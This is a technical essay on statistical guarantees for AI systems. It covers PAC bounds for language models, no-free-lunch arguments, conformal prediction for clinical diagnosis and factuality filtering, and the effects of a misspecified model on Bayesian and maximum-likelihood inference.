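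The prior may depend on other data. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes that building the prior from earlier tasks can tighten the bound. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) centres the prior on a language model before fine-tuning, so the penalty covers only what fine-tuning changed.

### Bounds for language models

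*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over a document. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

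Tokens in the same text depend on one another, so the researchers treated whole documents as the i.i.d. cases. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. The researchers capped it by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the predictions. To shorten the model's description, they trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to the network's weights. They rounded those numbers to a few levels. The model can then be rebuilt from the list and the random seed.

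For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits with the special training and 70.76 bits without it. However, the ordinary model did much better on held-out text, with a loss of 4.35 bits compared with 10.53 for the compressed model. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covered a model of little practical use.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a case, which raises n to as much as 1.2 trillion. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the product step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality fails. Azuma's inequality instead compares each token's loss with its expected loss given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever that text was, so a proof can handle the factors one at a time, starting from the last. Sums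 of such differences are called martingales.

With so many cases, models with much longer descriptions could still get useful bounds. Public versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models, compressed to about two bits per parameter, got bounds of 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.97 for guessing. The larger model predicted better, but its bound was worse because its description was longer.

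Without the independence assumption, the bound covers only the expected loss on next tokens redrawn from their true distribution after contexts already in the data. It does not cover new contexts, and almost every conversation with a chatbot is a new context. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on the redrawn tokens just by memorising the original ones. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it tracked accuracy on other tasks very closely. That is decent evidence that the measure matters, but it comes from one family of models and does not extend the guarantee to new contexts.

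In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token bound by accounting for how much the loss varies. The main part of the penalty now grows with C, the model's description length in nats per training token (a nat is 1.44 bits), instead of √C. This makes the penalty smaller because C is well below 1. For a typical model with 20 training tokens and three bits per parameter, they put the total penalty at about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11. They also estimated that the information training puts into a model grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, which suggests that counting parameters increasingly overstates the complexity of large models. But the bound still covers only redrawn tokens, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that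 the quality of what a model writes may matter more.

The newest work, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), bounds a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, after training in which a program checks each answer. This is closer to what a buyer would ask about than what earlier work bounded. The penalty covers only the update to an existing base model. Zhu, Alur and Kang first train a large update without restrictions, then use it to train a tiny one, and round the tiny one's values. The theorem doesn't restrict how the developer finds the final update, so the large one adds nothing to the penalty. The model's answers are random, so they treat the random numbers behind each answer as part of the case, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt,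 the random numbers and the update.

At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the compressed model and 9 to 51 points above that of the base model. The compressed model kept 84% to 97% of the unrestricted model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues note that the bounds require the deployment distribution to match the training distribution. The theorem also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts, but the model may well have been trained on some of them, since they come from public collections, several of which are years older than the model.

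These bounds give weaker guarantees than an ordinary test on fresh data. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing on 4,096 fresh prompts gives a margin of about 2 points at the same confidence, regardless of the model's size and without compressing it. The bounds from training data are more interesting as a partial explanation of why models with billions of parameters do not simply memorise, and they can help when fresh data are scarce.

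They can also help when developers reuse the same data too many times. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) considers an AI agent that tries many machine learning methods and checks each against the same validation data. The agent then describes its best method in a message of at most B tokens, and a second system that has not seen the validation data rebuilds the model from that message. There are at most V^(B+1) possible messages, where V is the vocabulary size, however long the agent searched. With 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100,000 validation cases, the description-length formula gives a penalty of about 0.07. The guarantee applies only to the rebuilt model, not to the agent's original.

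### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorems

The document and task bounds assume that training cases and future cases come independently from one distribution. Real training corpora fit this assumption poorly, because web pages copy one another and developers filter what they collect. Even if past cases fit it, future cases might not, which is an instance of a problem the philosopher David Hume described in the 18th century. People expect bread to nourish them because it has done so before, which assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this, because the world could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because relying on past success already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

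A PAC bound is proved mathematically, but the proof assumes that new cases resemble old ones, so the bound cannot justify that assumption.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer formalized a related worry in the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with an example. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, because whatever it predicts each day, one of the two outcomes makes it right and the other makes it wrong. So if all histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of one half, including a rule that always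 predicts the opposite of what happened before.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This is consistent with the bounds above, which guarantee only that a model with a short description and a low training error will probably do well. When labels are random, there is almost never a short model that fits a large sample, so the training error stays near one half and the bound is correctly high.

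Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly object to averaging over all histories with equal probability. Doing so amounts to assuming that past cases carry no information about future ones, so learning fails. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his own too, and that it is unclear what a probability distribution over such possible worlds would mean. They seem right to the extent that the theorems give no reason to expect learning to fail.

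A weaker conclusion holds without the averaging. Any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In one textbook version, if a rule sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is always a situation in which its expected error rate is above a quarter while another rule makes no errors. So every such rule has a bias towards some situations, and that bias cannot come from the data alone.

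### Guarantees relative to a model class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this conclusion but deny that it undermines standard methods. Many learning algorithms take both data and a model class, which is a set of candidate models that the user chooses. The user's assumptions about the world go into the class, and the algorithm should do as well as possible relative to it.

For a finite class and enough i.i.d. cases, the model with the lowest training error is likely to have a true error close to the best in the class. Suppose every model's training error is within ε of its true error. The chosen model's true error is then at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than that of the best model, which is at most the best model's true error plus ε. So the chosen model's true error is within 2ε of the best model's. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 i.i.d. cases, 2ε is about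 4.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The argument gives no reason to think that the class contains a good model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that a preference for simple models can be justified relative to a chosen class, but not absolutely. The description-length bound shows why, because the code determines which models count as simple, and the bound holds for any code that the developer fixes in advance.

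In practice, a bad choice of class is a smaller worry than a failure of the i.i.d. assumption. A bad class leads to a high training error or a long description, and either one makes the bound large. A failure of the i.i.d. assumption can leave the bound small. For example, the tester who submitted one prompt 1,000 times could get a very small bound for a bad chatbot. Guarantees relative to a class still need the i.i.d. assumption, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply does not justify it.

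### The charge of circularity

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that PAC learning is "epistemically circular" when the target is a true probability. Their standard example is the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened so far. PAC theory judges a learner by how often its answer is wrong. But rain tomorrow would not show whether the right forecast was 30% or 90%, so a learner could count its errors only if it already knew the true probability. Kim and Kang hold that PAC learning deals with this through the i.i.d. assumption, under which all the samples come from occasions with the same true probability. That is already a claim about what is to be learned. They add that no finite record can establish such an assumption, so it must be adopted as an axiom.

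The proof has weak steps. I.i.d. sampling does not require every case to be of the same kind. Drawing balls from a box of red and blue ones, and putting each back, gives i.i.d. draws of both colours. A PAC sample can likewise mix occasions with different true probabilities, as long as the mixture stays the same. Kim and Kang also say that a learner must by definition be able to compute its error, but the PAC definition only requires the error to be probably below a limit.

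A forecast can also be scored when the true probability is unknown. The loss in the language-model bounds depends only on the model's prediction and the token that came next. This loss can be measured and bounded, although its value does not show how much of it was unavoidable.

The chatbot guarantee is not circular either. It assumes that the prompts come independently from one population, which is compatible with a failure rate of 1% or 90%. The 20 failures in 1,000 replies rule out 90%. Kim and Kang object that the data contribute nothing, because a PAC guarantee holds whatever the record contains. The theorem does hold for any record, but the 5.9% bound depends on the number of failures.

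Hume's point still holds. A thousand past cases cannot prove that the next one will come from the same distribution. Kim and Kang are right that this assumption needs support from somewhere else, though they accept that PAC theory is very useful in practice. Their example of learning without this assumption is a finite collection of all the sentences people have used up to some date. A machine with the whole collection can find the probability of any sentence in it by counting, but they concede that this does not cover sentences nobody has used yet.

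### Random draws from a known list

Testers can make the i.i.d. assumption true by the way they choose their cases. Suppose the company has a list of the two million prompts that its chatbot received in October. A tester uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 of them, allowing repeats, and tests the chatbot on those. The draws are independent and come from one distribution because of how the tester made them, even if the prompts resemble one another or come from the same few people. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues likewise observe that the independence of text samples depends on how people sample from a set, not on what the set contains.

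This is consistent with the correction for prompts written from one template, where the 520 prompts were a sample used to represent a wider population of harmful requests. If the 520 prompts are instead the whole population, random draws from them are independent, but the result applies only to those 520.

A developer can also draw training documents at random from a fixed corpus, and then bound the model's average loss over the entire corpus, including documents that training never used. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues describe a similar bound for passages cut from a fixed collection of text. They point out that the bound's probability then refers to the draws from that collection, not to the process that produced the text.

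Drawing prompts at random from an existing list comes closer than anything else here to justifying the i.i.d. assumption, because the assumption then depends on a procedure rather than on a claim about the world. Outsiders can inspect the random number generator and check that the list is complete. Hume's problem of induction barely affects the result, since the company could in principle test every prompt on the list and samples only to save work.

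For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the list. If schools start using the chatbot in November, the October list may contain no prompts from children. The 5.9% bound still holds for October, but applying it to November requires an argument that the two months are alike, perhaps because the users and the product have not changed. That argument may be good, but it rests on knowledge about the users, and drawing more prompts from October does not strengthen it. The company can instead keep drawing at random from new uses as they occur. This extends the list, but the next use is always outside it.

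## What does exchangeability guarantee?

A bound from the October list covers only the prompts on that list. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next case if that case and the past ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable.

### Draws without replacement and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose a box holds ten prompts and a chatbot fails on three of them. A tester draws two prompts at random without putting the first one back. If the first is a failure, the chance that the second is also a failure falls from 3/10 to 2/9, so the draws are not independent. But a failure followed by a pass has probability 3/10 × 7/9, and a pass followed by a failure has probability 7/10 × 3/9. Both equal 7/30, so the draws are exchangeable.

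Cases can also be exchangeable when one outcome makes the same outcome more likely later. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of Pólya's urn. In one version, the urn starts with one red and one blue marble, and each marble drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Every red draw raises the chance of red on the next draw, but the order of the colours doesn't change the probability of a sequence. For example, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which are both 1/12.

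De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, which means that it behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew every case independently from it. For the urn, this means picking a share of red between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and then drawing red with that probability on every draw. Early draws help predict later ones only because they carry information about the share.

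De Finetti's theorem can fail for finite sequences. Two draws without replacement from a box with one red and one blue ball always give different colours, which is impossible under any mixture of i.i.d. draws. But if the cases are a small part of a longer exchangeable sequence, a mixture approximates their joint distribution well.

For a chatbot in continuous use, exchangeability is therefore not much weaker than i.i.d. in practice. It still assumes one fixed population, although nobody needs to know which. If failures become more common every month, orderings with the failures near the end are more probable than others, and exchangeability no longer holds. So the weaker assumption does little to solve Hume's problem. Its advantages are that it covers sampling without replacement and is enough for the proof below.

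### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction starting in the late 1990s. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002 and requires training the model only once.

Suppose a clinic has a model that uses a photograph of a skin condition to assign a probability to each possible diagnosis. The clinic also has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, none of which the developer used for training. It wants sets of diagnoses that contain the right one 90% of the time.

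1. Score the past cases. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly on that case.
2. Take the quantile. Sort the n scores and use the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
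3. Form the answer set. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives eczema 60%, psoriasis 25%, melanoma 10% and something else 5%, the set contains eczema and psoriasis.

The set contains the right diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis has a score no higher than the threshold. The same fixed formula produced the new patient's score and the 99 old ones, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. If there are also no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. It falls below the 90th smallest old score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

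The coverage (the probability that the set contains the right answer) is at least 1 − α. Without ties, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Even a useless model gets 90% coverage, but its sets will be large. With fewer than nine past cases, the position in step 2 is higher than the number of scores, so the clinic has to include every diagnosis.

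However, the clinic must treat the past cases and the new one alike. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, warn that keeping only the calibration cases that the model got right would break exchangeability. The guarantee also fails if the clinic tries two models on the 99 cases, keeps the one with the lower error and calibrates it on the same cases. The company with 50 versions of its chatbot had the same selection problem.

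### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over both the next patient and the 99 cases the clinic happened to collect. But a clinic usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of patients, so it cares about the coverage it gets with its own calibration set, which may be above or below 90%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for i.i.d. cases without tied scores, this coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution in the worked case. The proof replaces each score with the share of the population that has a lower score. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage is the threshold's share, so it is the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 101), or about three percentage points.

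About 46% of clinics that follow this procedure will therefore have coverage below 90%, and about 6% will have coverage below 85%. The standard deviation of coverage is nine percentage points with nine calibration cases and just under one point with 999.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured coverage on images of colon tissue, which a model sorted into nine types. With a target of 90% and only 10 calibration cases, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the theoretical prediction (0.85¹⁰, or about 20%). With 200 cases the shortfall disappeared. They worry that clinicians who hear that the guarantee holds for any sample size will calibrate on far too few cases.

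A clinic can reduce the chance of coverage below 90% to about 2.5% by using a stricter threshold, the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. Like the chatbot's guarantee, this one has a bound (at least 90% coverage) and a separate confidence level (about 97.5%). The stricter threshold makes the prediction sets larger. The guarantee also requires i.i.d. cases, because under exchangeability alone the calibration scores may be unrepresentative as a group, however many there are.

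### Marginal and conditional coverage

The 90% is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the nine tenths of patients who are easy to diagnose and 45% of the rest, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This overall figure is called marginal coverage, and the figure within a given group, or for patients with given features, is called conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes this problem, in which sets reach the target by covering mainly the easy cases.

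*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for every possible input x, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can achieve this when inputs vary continuously and each exact input therefore has probability zero.

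The proof works by slightly changing the population. For any photograph x and any diagnosis y, however implausible, we replace a tiny share ε of the real population with copies of x that have diagnosis y. In this altered population, everyone with exactly the photograph x has diagnosis y, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. A sample of n cases contains one of the copies with probability at most nε, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore include y with probability at least 90% − nε in the real population too. Since ε can be as small as we like, that probability must be at least 90%.

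Since x and y were arbitrary, every patient's set must include each diagnosis at least 90% of the time. A clinic could do equally well by ignoring the photographs and listing every diagnosis for a random 90% of patients and none for the others. When the prediction is a number, such as blood pressure, the intervals have infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If the intervals miss at most 0.5% of all patients, they miss at most 5% of any such group. This makes the intervals very wide, but the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once.

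The impossibility results don't rule out a guarantee within each of a few groups that the clinic names in advance. In Mondrian conformal prediction, the clinic calibrates separately within each group, so the threshold for a patient under 25 comes from past patients under 25. Exchangeable cases remain exchangeable within a group, so the rank argument still works there.

The clinic can also group past cases by their correct diagnosis. To decide whether melanoma belongs in a new patient's set, it compares the score for melanoma with the scores of past melanoma cases only. The sets then include melanoma for at least 90% of the patients who have it.

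The repair needs more data because the sample size that matters is now the number of cases in each group. A diagnosis with fewer than nine past cases goes into every prediction set. The repair also doesn't help a poorly served group that nobody has identified.

### Conformal risk control

A set either contains the right answer or misses it, but many errors come in degrees. Conformal risk control extends the method to such errors. For example, if patients can have several skin conditions at once, the clinic can use it to limit the average share of a patient's conditions that its list leaves out.

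The clinic needs a list of settings, ordered from least to most cautious. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must have no loss at all. Here that setting lists every condition. For a target of 10%, the clinic picks the least cautious setting at which

(total loss on the 99 past cases + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.10.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss for the new patient. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the rule allows at most nine misses among the 99 past cases, which gives the 90th smallest score again.

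The proof is close to one that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for ordinary coverage. If the clinic already knew the new patient's conditions, it could pick the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all 100 cases was at most 10%. That choice would not depend on the order of the cases, so by exchangeability the new patient's expected loss at this setting equals the expected average, which is at most 10%. The clinic's actual setting is at least as cautious, because the clinic allowed for the worst possible loss on the new patient. More caution never raises the loss, so the expected loss at the actual setting is also at most 10%.

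This guarantee has the same limits as the coverage guarantee, since it averages over both patients and calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues point out that their criticism does not generally apply to some related methods, such as risk-controlling prediction sets.

### Factual claims in generated text

A language model can give so many different answers to a question that a set of them would be of little use. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead proposed removing doubtful claims from a single answer. (Conformal Alignment, a related method, selects whole answers.)

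A program first splits the answer into claims that someone could check separately. For example, a sentence that gives a city's country and the century it was founded contains two claims. Another program gives each claim an uncertainty score, and the system deletes every claim that scores above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the developer collects past answers and has their claims checked. The conformal score of a past answer is the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims, because deletion removes every false claim when the threshold is below that value. With 99 past answers and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 20th smallest conformal score. By the same argument about ranks, the new answer's conformal score is above the threshold with probability 80/100. At least 80% of the shortened answers should therefore contain no false claims, counting those with nothing left in them.

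This method uses one threshold for every prompt, so its coverage can be uneven. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, let the threshold vary. They use one part of the calibration data to train a small network that estimates, from a prompt's text, how strict its threshold should be. They then divide each prompt's uncertainty scores by its estimate and run the usual procedure on a second part of the data. The overall guarantee holds even if the network's estimates are bad, because the network is fixed before the second part is used, but good estimates make the coverage more even.

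They tested the method on 300 answers per model for each of eight kinds of subject, including biographies, cities and films. The target was 80%. The last row of the table shows the group-wise repair, which requires knowing each prompt's category.

| Method | Mistral 7B: coverage by category | Mistral 7B: average gap from 80% | Gemma-3 12B: coverage by category | Gemma-3 12B: average gap from 80% |
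| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold | 73–86% | 3.60 points | 65–88% | 6.45 points |
| Adaptive | 79–82% | 0.87 points | 78–81% | 0.85 points |
| Separate threshold per category | 80–81% | 0.33 points | 79–81% | 0.50 points |

In experiments, the adaptive method came close to the group-wise repair without using the categories, but it does not guarantee coverage for each category. Its coverage also varied more across random splits of the data than coverage with a single threshold did.

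The adaptive method removed about 82% of the correct claims from Mistral's answers and 81% from Gemma's, and the single threshold removed almost the same share. On average, fewer than five claims per answer survived. The threshold has to be strict because one false claim makes an answer count as a failure, and the uncertainty scores only partly separate false claims from true ones. These are small models, and a model that makes fewer false claims would probably lose fewer true ones.

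"Correct" in these results also means that another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the claim as correct. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked its labels against human judgement on only 40 claims and found good but imperfect agreement.

### Individual decisions

A common objection to conformal prediction is that people make decisions about one case at a time, while marginal coverage describes an average. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point to applied papers that describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this description to misreading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about one particular interval.

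Even a doctor who reads the 90% correctly can't tell from the set which of its members is more likely. Doctors need probabilities to weigh one kind of mistake against another. In the worked example, the set left out melanoma, which the model gave a 10% chance. Missing a melanoma can be far worse than an unnecessary referral to a specialist, so a doctor who saw the 10% and had reason to trust it would probably refer the patient.

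In reply, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) showed that prediction sets are optimal for cautious decision makers, who want the best possible result in the worst case. If the doctor knows only that the set probably contains the right diagnosis, she has no basis for treating one diagnosis in it as more likely than another, and it makes sense to choose the treatment whose worst result across the set is least bad. Hullman and colleagues answer that this strategy may not suit a given use. The strategy also ignores every diagnosis outside the set, including melanoma in the example.

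Decisions need a stronger kind of coverage when they affect the outcome, as when a doctor picks a treatment. Suppose a set of possible outcomes for each treatment has 90% coverage. A doctor who uses these sets to choose may tend to pick a treatment when its set is misleadingly favourable, so coverage for the chosen treatments can fall below 90%. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore requires coverage of the outcome under whichever action the sets lead to, and shows that this is enough to justify a worst-case decision rule.

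We think a better reply is that hospitals also make decisions about many patients at once. A clinic might treat patients immediately if their set contains a single diagnosis and refer everyone else. Marginal coverage limits the share of all patients whose set omits the right diagnosis. But if half of the patients get a single diagnosis, up to 20% of those diagnoses could be wrong without violating the 90% guarantee.

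The clinic can also choose guarantees that reflect how serious each error is. If it calibrated melanoma separately with a 99% target, the prediction set would include melanoma for at least 99% of the patients who have it, on average over calibration sets. This requires at least 99 past melanoma cases to be useful, because with fewer the method adds melanoma to every set. But a patient who wants to know their own chance of having melanoma needs a probability that is accurate for people like them, which coverage does not provide.

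## What happens when the assumed model of the data is wrong?

An estimate of a patient's own chance of having melanoma usually comes from a statistical model, such as a formula that relates the chance to age and skin type. The model is correctly specified if the processes it allows include the one that actually generated the data.

The usual confidence interval around a fitted curve, a Bayesian posterior (the probability of each candidate given the data) and any method that infers people's goals from their behaviour all depend on the assumed model being right. Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper-Pearson bound, the PAC bounds and conformal prediction are agnostic, meaning that they hold for any true distribution if the cases meet their sampling assumptions.

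### Convergence to the closest wrong model

Suppose cases come independently from a distribution g, and an analyst fits a family of distributions f_θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that makes the observed cases most probable. This is the θ with the highest average of ln f_θ(x) over the cases. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows where the estimate ends up. As cases accumulate, the average approaches

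E[ln f_θ(X)] = E[ln g(X)] − KL(g‖f_θ).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the PAC-Bayes bounds. It is the average of ln(g(x)/f_θ(x)) over cases drawn from g, and it is zero only if f_θ equals g. Since E[ln g(X)] does not depend on θ, the estimate converges to the θ with the smallest divergence. That θ gives the true distribution if the family contains g, and otherwise the member of the family closest to g by this measure.

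The usual standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n whether or not the family contains g. So when the model is wrong, collecting more data only narrows the intervals around the wrong answer.

### Underestimating the tail

Suppose the losses from a system follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and an analyst fits a normal curve to them. The closest normal curve has the true mean and the true variance. The true probability of a loss more than k standard deviations above the mean is

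(1/π) × (arctan(1/k) − k/(1 + k²)).

| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | Under the normal curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 44 |
| 4 | 1 in 320 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in a billion |

The two curves nearly agree at two standard deviations but differ by a factor of almost a million at six. With 10,000 losses whose mean and standard deviation match the true ones, the normal model gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.6 in a billion for the probability of a loss beyond six standard deviations. With a million losses, the interval narrows to between 0.94 and 1.04 in a billion.

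A million losses would include about 950 beyond that level, so anyone who looked at the largest ones would notice the problem. But a sample of 300 losses has a 75% chance of including none. Counting the losses beyond a level that the tester fixed in advance avoids the problem, because the method is valid for any distribution. If 3 of 3,000 losses exceed the level, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of exceeding it is 0.26%, a much weaker guarantee than one in a billion.

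### Robust standard errors

A wrong model can also give the wrong standard error for its estimate. Suppose an engineer records 100 gaps between failures of a system, with a mean of 10 hours and a standard deviation of 30 hours. She fits an exponential model, which assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, and estimates 0.1 failures per hour. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the model implies a standard error of 0.1/√100, or 0.01.

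A robust standard error, also called a sandwich estimator, uses the variation actually seen in the data. Write z for the derivative of ln f_θ(x) with respect to θ, and z′ for the derivative of z. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

Var(z) / (n × E[z′]²).

If the model is correct, Var(z) equals −E[z′] and the formula reduces to the usual one. For the failure gaps, the formula gives a standard error of 30/(10² × √100), or 0.03, so the 95% interval widens from 0.08–0.12 to 0.04–0.16 failures per hour.

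This correction still assumes independent gaps, a large sample and a finite variance for z. It can mislead in small samples, and the economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely making a further adjustment. The finite-variance condition fails in the tail example if the analyst wants a standard error for the fitted variance, because a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment.

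Robust standard errors also leave the estimate unchanged. *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2009) argues that if the model is seriously wrong, its parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptions of the data. Suppose nine in ten gaps between failures come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3⅓ hours, and the rest from one with a mean of 70 hours. This mixture has the mean and standard deviation that the engineer saw. The chance of another failure within an hour is 23%, but her model gives about 10%, and even the top of her robust interval gives 15%.

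### Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If every hypothesis is wrong, weak evidence can produce extreme confidence. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with a model that allows only two rates, 20% and 80%. Suppose these are failure rates and the analyst starts at even odds. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by four, and each pass divides them by four. If the true rate is 50%, the two hypotheses are equally wrong. Yet in 37% of samples of 100 cases, failures and passes split 55 to 45 or more unevenly, in one direction or the other, which gives one hypothesis odds of at least a million to one.

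With a richer model, the posterior usually concentrates near the closest candidate, as *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proved under certain conditions. But the posterior's width is generally wrong because it follows the usual standard error instead of the robust one, as Bochkina explains in the review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022). For the failure gaps, a 95% posterior interval would contain even the long-run rate only about half the time. In other problems, the coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

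The published version of the linear-model work, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), reports a worse failure, in which the posterior did not concentrate near the closest candidate. They simulated ordinary linear regression with 50 possible inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. The model assumed equal noise in every case, but a coin flip decided whether each case was noisy or had all its inputs and its outcome set to exactly zero. The zero cases seem harmless because they lie on the correct line.

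When the noise really was equal, Bayesian inference did very well. With the coin flips, it favoured models with too many inputs and was overconfident about its accuracy. Up to about 100 cases, its average squared error was about three times the lowest the model allowed. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50.

This happens because a Bayesian forecast averages over many candidates. Here the average had a small variance at the zero cases and a larger one elsewhere, which no single candidate allows. It therefore gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than the best candidate did, even though it mixed candidates that predicted badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can also be a sign that the model or prior is wrong. After about 90 cases, the average led the best candidate by a margin that would have a probability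 below one in ten trillion if the model and prior were right.

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × (probability of the data under θ)^η.

The result is a tempered posterior. With η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the example with two failure rates, η = 0.1 turns odds of a million to one into four to one.

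Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for η. For each value, it goes through the cases in order and measures how well the candidates in the current posterior predict the next case. One version averages the candidates' individual losses, so bad candidates raise the loss even when the mixture predicts well. SafeBayes picks the η with the lowest total loss. In the simulations, it predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong and about as well when it was right. Choosing η by standard Bayesian methods failed because hypercompression makes values near 1 look good.

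Bochkina argues that the choice of prior and the large number of inputs relative to cases pull the posterior away from the best candidate in this example. One setting she objects to, a noise parameter of 40, may be a misprint, since the 2014 report gives 1/40, which matches the true noise. The same prior also worked well when the noise was equal across cases, and most of the other priors that Grünwald and van Ommen tried did not help, so the wrong noise model seems to be the main cause. Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose a nasty example, but they cite several real data sets on which SafeBayes did substantially better.

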